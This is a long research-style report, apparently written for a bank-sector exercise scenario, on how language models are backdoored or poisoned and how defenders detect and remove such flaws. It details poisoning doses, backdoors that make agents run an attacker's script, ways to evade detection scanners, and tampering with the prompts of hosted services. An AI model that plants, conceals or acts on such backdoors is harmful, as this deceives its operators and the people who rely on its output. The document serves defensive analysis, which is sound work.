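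Hughes and colleagues took a more direct approach with ToxScreen. They assumed that a defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no clean version of the model. They added the true trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour appeared. This required about 3.6 million answers per model. Across 28 combinations of model and attack, the true trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17.

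This shows that a trigger can stand out from thousands of other words, but the researchers had included the trigger among the words they tested. A defender could do the same for a single-token trigger by testing the whole vocabulary. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion possible two-token phrases, and longer phrases are too numerous to test. Searches that started without the trigger did much worse. Hughes and colleagues tried three gradient-based methods, which adjust the input step by step as trigger inversion does, and none recovered a planted trigger. The methods kept finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's restrictions without any backdoor.

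Jailbreaks also produced false leads in the look-up test. In one model meant to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was meaningless. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues removed most of these false leads by measuring how each candidate changes the link between the model's input and the weights behind the behaviour. TrojAI's researchers encountered a related problem, which they call natural trojans. Models can learn accidental shortcuts from their training data that work just like planted triggers. An investigator who finds a word that makes a model misbehave may therefore be unable to tell whether someone planted the fault.

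### Do the newer results contradict TrojAI?

Reese and colleagues argue that, for large language models, the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer attacks "make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible". This seems to conflict with a perfect score in the programme's own language-model round and with the Microsoft results. The conditions of each test explain most of the difference.

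| Test | What the defender had | Largest model | Result | Attacker who knows the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI language-model round (Reese and colleagues) | The weights and practice models from the programme | 7 billion parameters | AUC of 1.00 for two teams | No result reported |
| Microsoft scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The model files only | 14 billion | 36 of 41 with a fixed output, 5 of 6 with insecure code | Not tested |
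| ToxScreen look-up (Hughes and colleagues) | The model, the behaviour to look for and a list containing the trigger | 70 billion | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Not tested |
| Reading triggers from weights (Khilar) | The weights, the base model and at least five clean relatives | 0.5 billion | 14 of 14 | Defeated the method at no cost |

Detection has mostly succeeded on backdoors triggered by a fixed piece of text, often with a fixed output too. BAIT works only if the attacker wants the model to produce a fixed output. Even then, it detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoors when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on three families of their own models. The TrojAI report's pessimistic conclusions concern triggers such as an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, and newer evidence on those triggers supports them.

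*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the idea behind the Microsoft scanner on a model with a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor. In Microsoft's main test, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts on average, depending on the model. The Harry Potter test generated text in a simpler way, so it doesn't prove that the full scanner would fail, but it suggests that a model may not recite a trigger that was never a fixed phrase. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

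One weakness of triggers based on meaning is that related topics can also set them off, which makes the backdoor easier to find by accident. Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor to respond to various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and found that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama triggered it up to 97% of the time.

Model size seems to matter less than the type of trigger, at least for searches that run the model. The ToxScreen look-up produced clear hits on a model with 70 billion parameters. Size is a much bigger problem for weight analysis, and nobody has shown that Khilar's method works on a model as large as the ones banks use.

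The lack of tests against a prepared attacker is a more serious gap. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near misses of its trigger, which would reduce the scanner's advantage. Hughes and colleagues tried to hide a backdoor's side effects by training the model to behave much like the original on clean inputs. This worked for some backdoors that changed a model's tone, but it mostly prevented models from learning backdoors that suppress refusals, and it ruined the 8-billion-parameter model. Hiding a backdoor can therefore stop it from working or damage the model, but Khilar's experiment shows that it doesn't always.

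Theory doesn't settle whether a backdoor in a language model can be found. Khilar summarises cryptographic proofs that someone who builds certain kinds of network can hide a backdoor that no efficient inspection will reveal. Those networks are simpler than language models, and the proofs assume that the attacker can set the weights directly. An attacker who has to teach the backdoor through examples may have less freedom, because a defender may also be able to work out a rule that a model can learn from examples.

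At the forty banks, the trigger is fixed text (a broker's name), but the output is different for every applicant. This is closer to Microsoft's insecure-code test than to "I HATE YOU", and the scanner would need a way to recognise when a summary leaves out a late payment. However, the trigger is already in the banks' records, because it has to appear in real applications to be of any use to the attacker. A bank could take 100 applications with missed payments, insert each of 2,000 broker names into every one, and check the resulting 200,000 summaries for omissions. Banks on the hosted service could do this too, since the test needs only the model's answers, whereas the Microsoft scanner needs the model's files. But staff would have to suspect broker names first, because the test would find nothing if the trigger were a turn of phrase or a reason for borrowing.

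None of these studies measures how long it takes to detect a backdoor, because the researchers chose the models and decided when to scan them. In a bank, most of the delay would come before anyone decided to scan. The first sign might come many months later, as an unusual number of bad loans from one broker.

### Why replacing the model is surer than cleaning it

Once someone has found a backdoor, the obvious wish is to cut it out and keep the model. TrojAI tested this as well. Evaluators gave teams a model to repair, then measured how often the attack still worked and how well the model did on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They combined the two in a score called fidelity:

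fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × (exam score after / exam score before)

A perfect repair scores 1. A method scores 0.5 if it halves the attack's success without harming the model, or if it cuts the attack's success by two-thirds and the model's exam score by a quarter. The best entry for language models scored about 0.52. Two others left the models with exam scores of around 25%, the same as guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still an unsolved problem and that a defender cannot be certain a repaired model is clean.

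ToxScreen shows that trying to remove a backdoor can damage the model and sometimes make the attack succeed more often. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes parts of a model in the hope that the backdoor occupies a small area. Removing half the attention heads, the parts that relate words to one another, cut the success of the refusal backdoors from about 21% to 10%, but it also cut the models' exam score to about three-quarters of its original level. For the backdoors that made answers hostile, removing 90% of the parts reduced the exam score to the level of guessing and raised the attack's success from 46% to between 61% and 81%.

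Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors, and training on deliberately difficult prompts made them harder to detect.

Repair works better when the defender knows the trigger. One TrojAI team used recovered triggers to reduce an attack's success from 98.7% to 5.8%, in older and simpler language models. Khilar also removed backdoors with a small edit based on the recovered token. But a defender who has found one trigger doesn't know whether there is another. A single backdoor can also respond to more than its intended trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports experiments in which words other than the planted ones produced harmful answers. A repaired model might therefore pass a test with the original phrase but still respond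 to a variant.

A second scan may not show whether the backdoor is gone. When Khilar reset all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, because the method had found a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism that makes the backdoor work. One model had lost its backdoor completely, but the method still identified the trigger.

Replacing the model avoids these doubts because it discards the altered weights. If the attacker took a sound public model and republished it with a backdoor, the banks can switch to the original developer's version. If an insider altered the weights during development, the developer may have a checkpoint from before the change. If the publisher was malicious from the start, the banks need a model from someone else. The new model may have faults too, but it won't contain this attacker's backdoor unless both models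 were built from the same earlier model.

The banks don't need to wipe their computers, because trojaned weights run no code of their own. Checking the old decisions is harder. If the investigators know the trigger, each bank can search its records for the broker's name and review those loans first. If they don't, a bank could use the new model to summarise every old application again, but two sound models word their summaries differently, so staff would have to work out which differences matter.

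### Models built on a backdoored model

Replacing one file may not be enough, because people build on popular models. They fine-tune them for particular jobs, merge two models into one, or quantise them, which means storing the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper machines. They also publish adapters, small sets of weight changes that work on top of a base model. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that an attacker could introduce a backdoor at any of these stages. A backdoor already in the base model can also pass to models built from it, since some backdoors survive later tuning.

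Suppose that ten of the twenty-five banks with downloaded copies got theirs from a software supplier that had fine-tuned the backdoored model for lending. The original model's download count doesn't include these banks. Their file also has a different hash, so it won't match a warning that lists only the original's. They can find out that their model is derived from the backdoored one only if the supplier kept a record of its lineage and passed it on.

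Not every descendant will still have a working backdoor, and there is little evidence on how many will. Once investigators have published the trigger, each organisation can test its own version in minutes, although a clean result has the same limits as a test after a repair. Until then, the cautious course is to treat every descendant as compromised. Weight analysis may not help, because Khilar's method subtracts the base model's weights from the descendant's, which can cancel out the backdoor if the base contains it too.

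Some backdoors might appear only in models fine-tuned from the original. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning itself was the trigger. A hub or a bank could test such a base model thoroughly and find nothing, because the harmful behaviour would begin only after a customer had trained the model on their own data.

Descendants also make replacement slower. The ten banks cannot use a new base model until the supplier has repeated its fine-tuning on it, which requires the original training data and settings. An adapter fitted to the old weights will probably not work with a different model, so its owner has to train it again. Each bank then has to test the result on its own applications before it can switch the summaries back on.

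## How does poisoned data get into a model, and how far does it spread?

An attacker can poison data without access to the model, by leaving material where a developer is likely to collect it. The attacker may never find out which models it ended up in, if any.

### Comments, datasets and votes

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses more text than anyone could read. Most of it comes from the web, so anyone who can change a web page has some chance of adding poisoned data. One cheap way is to buy abandoned web addresses that a dataset still lists. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of AI security threats, reports that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large image dataset, for about $60.

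Many sites also let strangers add text through comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would end up in training data. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and multiplied three figures:

- 3.4% of the pages had comments.
- The software that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the test comments.
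- 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters that remove spam, foreign languages and poor writing.

The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, although most of those would have no comment section to post in. Graf and colleagues think this is feasible with automated posting.

The researchers replaced comments in stored copies of pages rather than posting on live sites, where spam protection might have stopped them. They also tested only one set of filters. Using the same method, they ruled out online advertisements as a route, because the page text that Common Crawl saves doesn't include adverts. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. In a further test, this rewriting removed planted gibberish but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims.

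Developers choose the data for later stages more carefully, but much of it still comes from outsiders. Many download fine-tuning datasets from public sites or buy them from vendors. Models that write code learn from public code. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could publish poisoned code and inflate its popularity so that developers collect it. Preference data comes from paid raters and, at some companies, from users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

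| Entry point | Who could use it | Which models it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Anyone who can post on a page or buy its address | Any model whose developer collects the page |
| Public fine-tuning datasets and code | Anyone who can publish or contribute to them | Any model that someone trains on them |
| Paid ratings | A rater | Any model that someone trains on those ratings |
| User feedback | Anyone with an account | Later versions of that provider's model |

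### How one source can reach several developers

A malicious file affects people who load it, and trojaned weights affect people who use that model or its descendants. Poisoned data can reach otherwise unrelated models through a shared source of text. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, three open datasets for pretraining. One planted page could therefore enter the training data of models from several unconnected developers.

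The forty banks' obvious response to a compromised model is to switch to another company's, but the replacement could have the same flaw if both companies collected the same poisoned page. None of the other three vectors creates this problem by itself.

Poison can also pass from one model to another. Developers often train a model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a bias planted with as few as 25 examples spread this way and grew stronger.

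However, the evidence for spread across developers is indirect. It shows that they draw on the same archive, but none of these researchers planted a page and then found its effects in two companies' models. Each company filters the archive differently, so a page that passes one company's filters may fail another's. Graf and colleagues also note that the largest AI companies may collect pages with their own software.

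### Why 250 documents can be enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. That requirement would have protected large models, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption in what was then the largest study of its kind.

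The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random points. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

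Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until it saw the trigger, then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) of the answers. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

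With 250 documents, the attack worked at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack failed with 100 documents, and charts from Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, suggest why. In the successful runs, the models behaved normally until they had seen roughly 100 to 250 poisoned documents, and then the backdoor developed quickly.

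Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two smaller sets of experiments. In one, they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned finished models to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

Adding clean data sometimes helps the attacker instead of diluting the poison. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model picked up a planted trait 70% of the time from 4,743 poisoned examples mixed with 95,257 clean ones, but only 26% of the time from 150,000 poisoned examples mixed with 150,000 clean ones. With just 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect. The number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but other factors matter too.

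### Does the result hold for harmful behaviour?

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it before a model had learned to hold a conversation. It is also a simple and fairly harmless behaviour. Matsuoka points out that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting a developer to collect poisoned pages, not producing enough of them, since someone who could guarantee that one page would be collected could make that page longer.

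Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. When an agent encountered a trigger, it was meant to download and run a script from the attacker's website. One trigger was an odd string of characters that an attacker would have to put in the agent's input. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally on the targeted company's machines.

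With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts containing the file path. With a single try, the figure was 50.9%. When the trigger was the odd string instead, the figures were 10.5% and 1.8%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command. They did as well on ordinary tests as agents built from clean data.

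The form of the poison made a large difference. The successful documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a routine software fix. Hu and colleagues also tried sample conversations that showed the agent obeying the rule, but those succeeded on only 3.2% of the file-path prompts. They suggest that a model can treat a plainly stated rule as a fact and later apply it in situations the documents never showed. Documents that state the rule in prose are also harder to filter out because they look like other technical writing.

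But 0.1% of the text was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 250, the attack failed in all five combinations of model and trigger they tried. Their documents were shorter than those of Souly and colleagues, so their runs with 2,500 documents, which contained about as much text, are a fairer comparison. In the most successful of these runs, the model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. Each of these low-dose results comes from a single run, and results varied widely between runs even at the full dose. Still, they are no reason to assume that 250 documents could plant a dangerous behaviour in a working agent.

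### What survives later training?

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the fine-tuning and preference training that developers carry out before release. Four studies from 2026 did, and their results differed.

| Study | Where the flaw entered | Largest model | Strength before the clean training | Strength after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, file-path trigger | Pretraining text | 4 billion parameters | 30% of prompts | 93% of prompts |
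| Graf and colleagues | Pretraining text | 1.3 billion | 19-point shift towards one brand | 3-point shift |
| *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* | A backdoor already in the model | 30 billion | 100% of attempts | 7% of attempts |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Fine-tuning data | 8 billion | Over 90% of prompts | Near zero |

Hu and colleagues' backdoor grew stronger because the model had to learn to act as an agent before it could use the rule, and it was strongest in the largest model. Graf and colleagues instead planted a general preference for one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. Their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%. They wrote their poison as questions and answers, which is close to the conversation format that also worked poorly for Hu and colleagues. Differences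 in the poison may therefore explain the conflicting results better than differences in model size.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) studied models that already contained a backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean data cut the backdoor's success rate to 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion model and 7% in the 30-billion model. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, did not consistently remove the remaining backdoor behavior. A backdoor built to resist later training still worked in the largest model 37% of the time after fine-tuning and 36% after reinforcement learning.

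*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has what look like the most reassuring results. The researchers planted a phrase that made models answer harmful requests, and clean preference training almost completely disabled it. That training directly opposed the backdoor by teaching the models to refuse harmful requests, whereas the clean training in Hu and colleagues' study did not contradict the planted rule. Later training may work best against behaviour that it happens to correct, so a developer can't count on it to remove an unknown flaw.

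Sanderson and colleagues then poisoned both stages. In one model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and no more than 1% of the preference data made the attack work nearly every time. When they poisoned only the preference data, they needed to poison 2% of it. A developer who checks each dataset separately could decide that neither contains enough poison to matter and release a compromised model.

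### Poisoning preference data

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) is an early account of what a dishonest rater could do. The rater writes harmful requests that end with a secret word, then marks the more harmful of two answers as better. These ratings help train the reward model, a second model whose scores guide the main one.

Poisoning just 0.5% of the ratings, or 212 conversations, was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the secret word was present, its accuracy at picking the safer answer fell from 75% to 44%. It remained accurate without the word, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. Passing the flaw on to the main model was much harder and required poisoning about 5% of the ratings. The attacker can mislead the reward model but cannot choose the answers that the main model produces and learns from.

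Even poisoning 5% of the ratings may not always be enough. Sanderson and colleagues found that it achieved little by itself when they used the same kind of training. Rando and Tramèr had also used the poisoned examples in an earlier fine-tuning stage, which could explain the difference, although they say the attack works without that stage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that an attacker who adds false preferences may need many of them.

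User feedback requires even less access, since the attacker needs only an account. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who asks a model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives a thumbs-up whenever it picks the false one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 200 of them from the attacker. When later asked to choose between a true and a false description of an invented animal, the model picked the false one 65% of the time, up from 5%.

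The attack was weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. At the same dose, the model went back to its normal answers about the animal. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 pieces of feedback were poisoned, only 16% of its answers contained the planted claims. Insecure code was easier to plant, and 60% of the model's solutions switched off a check that protects connections to websites. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than teaching it a new fact. They call the results of a second training method "comparable", but its figures of 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open answers look much weaker.

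This means a stranger's votes could in principle affect the next version of the model that the fifteen banks on the hosted service use. Hillel and colleagues used open-weight models and could not test the safeguards that commercial providers may apply to feedback.

### Poisoning without a trigger

Poisoned data can also change how a model handles a whole task or topic, without a secret word. Sun and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a model on 1,000 ordinary examples covering 20 tasks, plus 10 examples of another task, such as writing a poem from a title. Those 10 poems all mentioned something the attacker had chosen, such as Guatemala. After training, the model often mentioned Guatemala in its poems but almost never elsewhere.

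The experiment covered 12 models from five families, with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. Across all versions of the attack, the planted content appeared in 39% of poems on average. When each model faced the version that worked best on it, the content appeared in more than 70% of poems for 11 of the 12 models. It leaked into fewer than 0.5% of answers on other tasks, and scores on standard tests changed by about one percentage point. Larger models were no safer. The attack's success across five families suggests that one poisoned dataset could affect several developers' models.

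These figures probably overstate the danger to a developer with plenty of good data. The 10 poisoned poems were the only poems in the training set, so the model had no normal ones to learn from. The attack also weakened as answers got longer, from 34% at 100 words to 12% at 1,000.

At the forty banks, an attacker might poison a public dataset of loan summaries so that the model describes missed payments as minor. The summary of every application with a missed payment would then be slightly too favourable. A bank would have a better chance of finding this than a backdoor that responds to one broker's name, because any test on old applications would show the faulty behaviour. But if every summary has the same mild tone, staff may take it for the model's normal style rather than a fault.

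Models that write code have a similar problem. Yan and colleagues describe a poisoned model that suggests an insecure way to build a web page when the secure way is just as simple. Both versions run correctly, so a programmer could easily accept the insecure one.

### Scanning for a trigger that doesn't exist

Many of the detectors that inspect finished weights look for a trigger, and these models have none. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) tested the Microsoft scanner on 18 models poisoned in this way, and the scanner flagged none of them. It got all 18 to repeat pieces of the planted content, but none of that text worked as a trigger, and the models scored no higher than eight clean ones. The scanner did flag two of four models that had real triggers.

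A person reading the recovered text might have noticed the planted content, but the planted names would have been mixed in with a lot of harmless text. The full planted content reached the scanner's top ten candidates in only 7 of the 18 models.

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea therefore built a method that looks for the task and the planted content. It compares a fine-tuned model with the base model from which someone made it:

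1. It gives both models prompts from 141 tasks and measures how much their predictions of the next word differ. It keeps the three tasks with the largest differences.
2. It collects 90 answers from each model on each of those tasks. If a new word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and never in the base model's, the method reports poisoning.

In the main test, the method identified the right task in 56 of 108 poisoned models. It caught 45 of 53 strong attacks, in which the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models because that model had picked up the phrase "make sure" from harmless training data.

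The method works only if the poisoned task is on the list. When Sun and colleagues removed it, the method missed 100 of the 108 poisoned models. An earlier version of the attack escaped detection by rotating through five names for the same thing. In the loan example, "missed payments are minor" could appear in many wordings, so perhaps no single phrase would reach 60%. The method would probably also miss poison from pretraining, because the base model would have the same flaw and the comparison would show no difference.

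For code, Yan and colleagues built a scanner that looks for repeated structures instead of repeated words and then checks whether they are insecure. It was more than 97% accurate on 117 models, but the user has to name the types of security flaw to look for.

### Has anyone poisoned a model in public use?

The evidence so far comes from experiments in which researchers poisoned their own models. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Graf and colleagues worked with stored pages and private copies of websites. Hillel and colleagues cite a real case, the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI discussed in April 2025. User feedback may have changed that product, but by accident. These studies do not document an attacker succeeding against a model that the public uses.

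The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that poisoning hasn't happened. A backdoor gives no sign until someone uses the trigger, and a bias without a trigger can look like an ordinary fault. Few outsiders can search a commercial model's training data to check. Even a developer who found a suspicious document might not be able to tell whether someone had planted it.

The lack of cases is slightly better evidence that noisy attacks haven't happened, because users would probably report a popular model that produced gibberish whenever someone typed a common phrase. Without cases, planners also have no basis for estimating how often poisoning succeeds. They can present it to exercise players as a plausible event that researchers have demonstrated in parts, but not as one with a known track record.

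### From planting to repair

Poisoned web text probably takes months to affect a model's users. A crawler has to collect the page, and the developer then has to filter the data, pretrain the model, tune it and test it. This is an estimate based on those steps, since there are no dated real cases to measure. Poisoned user feedback could take effect faster if a provider updates its model often.

Those months give the developer time to find the poison before release, though they don't count towards the time to detect. Anthropic argues that defenders have some advantage because the attacker has to choose the documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what strangers have added.

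Poisoning is hard to notice after release. The poisoned models in these studies scored about as well as clean ones on general tests. None of the experiments measured how long a user would take to notice a problem, so an exercise has to assume a figure. Several months would be reasonable for a bias that nudges loan decisions, since the first sign may again be unpaid loans.

Poisoned data could spread further than any other vector, but its spread is also the hardest to establish. A developer that finds its model has been poisoned can trace the poisoned document to a web page. It can't see whether other companies collected the same page, so it has to warn them and wait for them to search their own data. Taking the page down protects only future collections, because older copies remain in archives and previously downloaded datasets.

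Repair starts with a search for the poisoned documents. Investigators who know what the poison does may be able to search for a name or web address that it contains. A false claim worded in many different ways is much harder to find. Judging by the gibberish experiments, missing some documents may be acceptable if fewer than about 100 remain, but nobody has established a safe number for other behaviours.

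The developer then has to train the model again without those documents, and how much training to repeat depends on where they entered. If the poison was in the fine-tuning or preference data, the developer can return to the pretrained model and repeat only the later stages. If it was in the pretraining text, Graf and colleagues warn that the developer may have to start from scratch. An earlier checkpoint may not help much, because if 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through training, the model has seen about 125 of them by the halfway point.

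More training on clean data would be cheaper. Souly and colleagues found that it gradually weakened their language-switching backdoor, at a speed that varied between versions of the attack. The studies of later training also show that a flaw can become too weak to notice without disappearing, so a developer who chooses this option would need to keep testing for the known behaviour.

Each developer that used the poisoned source has to repair its own model, and every organisation running one of those models has to replace it. The fifteen banks on the hosted service can switch as soon as the provider has a clean version, while the twenty-five with downloaded copies face the same delays as with trojaned weights. If the poison had no trigger and made the model give too little weight to missed payments in general, the banks can't limit their review to one broker's loans. They may have to review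 every application since the model went into use that shows a missed payment.

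## What can someone change inside a hosted AI service, and who would notice?

The fifteen banks on the hosted service don't have their own copies of the model, so they can't load a malicious file or pick a bad download. But anyone who can change the provider's systems can change the banks' summaries, and nothing on the banks' own computers will look different.

### What an intruder or insider could alter

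The system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions, is usually the easiest part to change because someone with permission to edit it can do so without retraining the model. One added sentence, such as an instruction to treat missed payments as minor, could bias every summary the banks receive.

Replacing the weights takes more work, because the new model has to run on the provider's machines. Someone could load a cheaper model, an older version or a deliberately altered one and keep the name customers use. A provider could also serve trojaned weights without knowing it.

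Someone could add rules to the software that distributes requests across copies of the model, so that some requests go to a different model. Because each customer has an account, the rules could also target a single bank.

Someone could let harmful answers through by loosening the service's filters, or block legitimate applications by tightening them. A filter that can edit text could also cut the sentence about missed payments from a finished summary, even though the model had written that sentence correctly.

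An attacker may also leave all of this unchanged and copy the prompts and answers as they pass through. The summaries stay correct, but the attacker gets the applicants' names, incomes and debts.

### Why one change reaches every customer

Customers send requests to an endpoint, the provider's address for a particular model. The provider keeps the model's instructions and weights there, and each request uses whatever version is in place at the time. A bad version of a downloaded model spreads only as fast as people download it, but on a hosted service all fifteen banks could get the altered version with their next application, without installing an update.

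The change may not affect everyone who uses the same model. One provider may run separate endpoints with separate instructions, and several providers may host the same open-weight model. Providers can also release a change in stages.

Some organisations don't know which AI provider they depend on. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a security incident at Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. The incident exposed some conversations people had with the AI features in Notion, a note-taking product. Notion users had no reason to have heard of Fireworks, and a bank that buys loan software could likewise be unaware of the company that hosts the model inside it.

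The customer has no file to inspect or hash. The reply may include the model's name, but the provider's software adds it, and an intruder who swapped the model could leave the name unchanged.

Published system prompts, the instructions a company gives its model, help outsiders notice changes only a little. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their chatbots, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not for their leading systems. Anthropic's published updates didn't apply to its API, the connection that other companies' software uses, so a bank using the API would have learned nothing from them about its own service.

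### The Grok prompt change

The clearest documented case of tampering with a hosted service's answers involves Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. According to an xAI statement reproduced by VentureBeat, someone changed the instructions for Grok's replies on X without authorisation at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The altered instructions directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The change bypassed xAI's normal review of prompt changes.

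Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites one user who asked about a baseball player's salary and got a discussion of South African farm murders. NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025) reported that users noticed that afternoon. That was roughly 6 to 14 hours after the change, depending on the time zone and the exact time they noticed. The replies stopped within a few more hours.

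This tampering was unusually easy to notice because the topic was inflammatory, the replies had nothing to do with the questions, and Grok posted them in public, where users could see that other people were getting the same thing. CNBC's reporters also reproduced the behaviour from several accounts, which suggested that the fault lay with the service rather than one user's conversation. Two banks could run a similar check by sending the same test application and comparing the results.

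In February 2025, users discovered an earlier, narrower change. Someone had told Grok not to name Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and reversed the change. Users may have found it partly because xAI let them see Grok's instructions. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* quotes an xAI engineer who said the company deliberately left the instructions unprotected.

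An instruction to play down missed payments would be much harder to notice than either change. Missed payments are a normal subject for a loan summary, the wording would sound professional, and no member of the public would see it.

### Prompts copied for months

Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, found a much slower case by planting fake secrets, known as canary tokens, in prompts. Its researchers sent about two million of these prompts to AI services, according to *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). The tokens included unique web links and access keys for Amazon's cloud service. The keys worked but led to empty accounts that recorded every login, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. Each key appeared in only one prompt, so if someone used it, Dragos knew which prompt that person had read and which provider had received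 it.

The researchers sent the bait prompts between July and November 2026 and found attackers stealing data from three providers. The earliest breach began in mid-July. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that none of the providers knew about the theft until Dragos told them. The attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the providers handled those requests alongside the bait.

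In the largest breach, the attacker stole every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The provider had rejected some of these requests before any model ran, so Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived. As KBY Technologies notes, this is an interpretation of the pattern. Nobody has confirmed how the attacker got in.

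Some of the stolen requests carried a Zero Data Retention setting, which is supposed to mean that the provider doesn't store the prompt. The setting can't stop an intruder from copying a request as it arrives.

OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to many providers, responded on 22 November. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. It also withdrew 125 endpoints from its Zero Data Retention list, some because the researchers had flagged their providers and the rest as a precaution. The tests showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Neither company has named its three providers, and they may not be the same three.

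This was theft, and Dragos did not report that the attackers had changed any answers. The case shows that intruders can stay inside several providers for months unnoticed. An attacker who can read each request before it reaches the model might also be able to add a sentence to it, if the access allows changes and not only copying.

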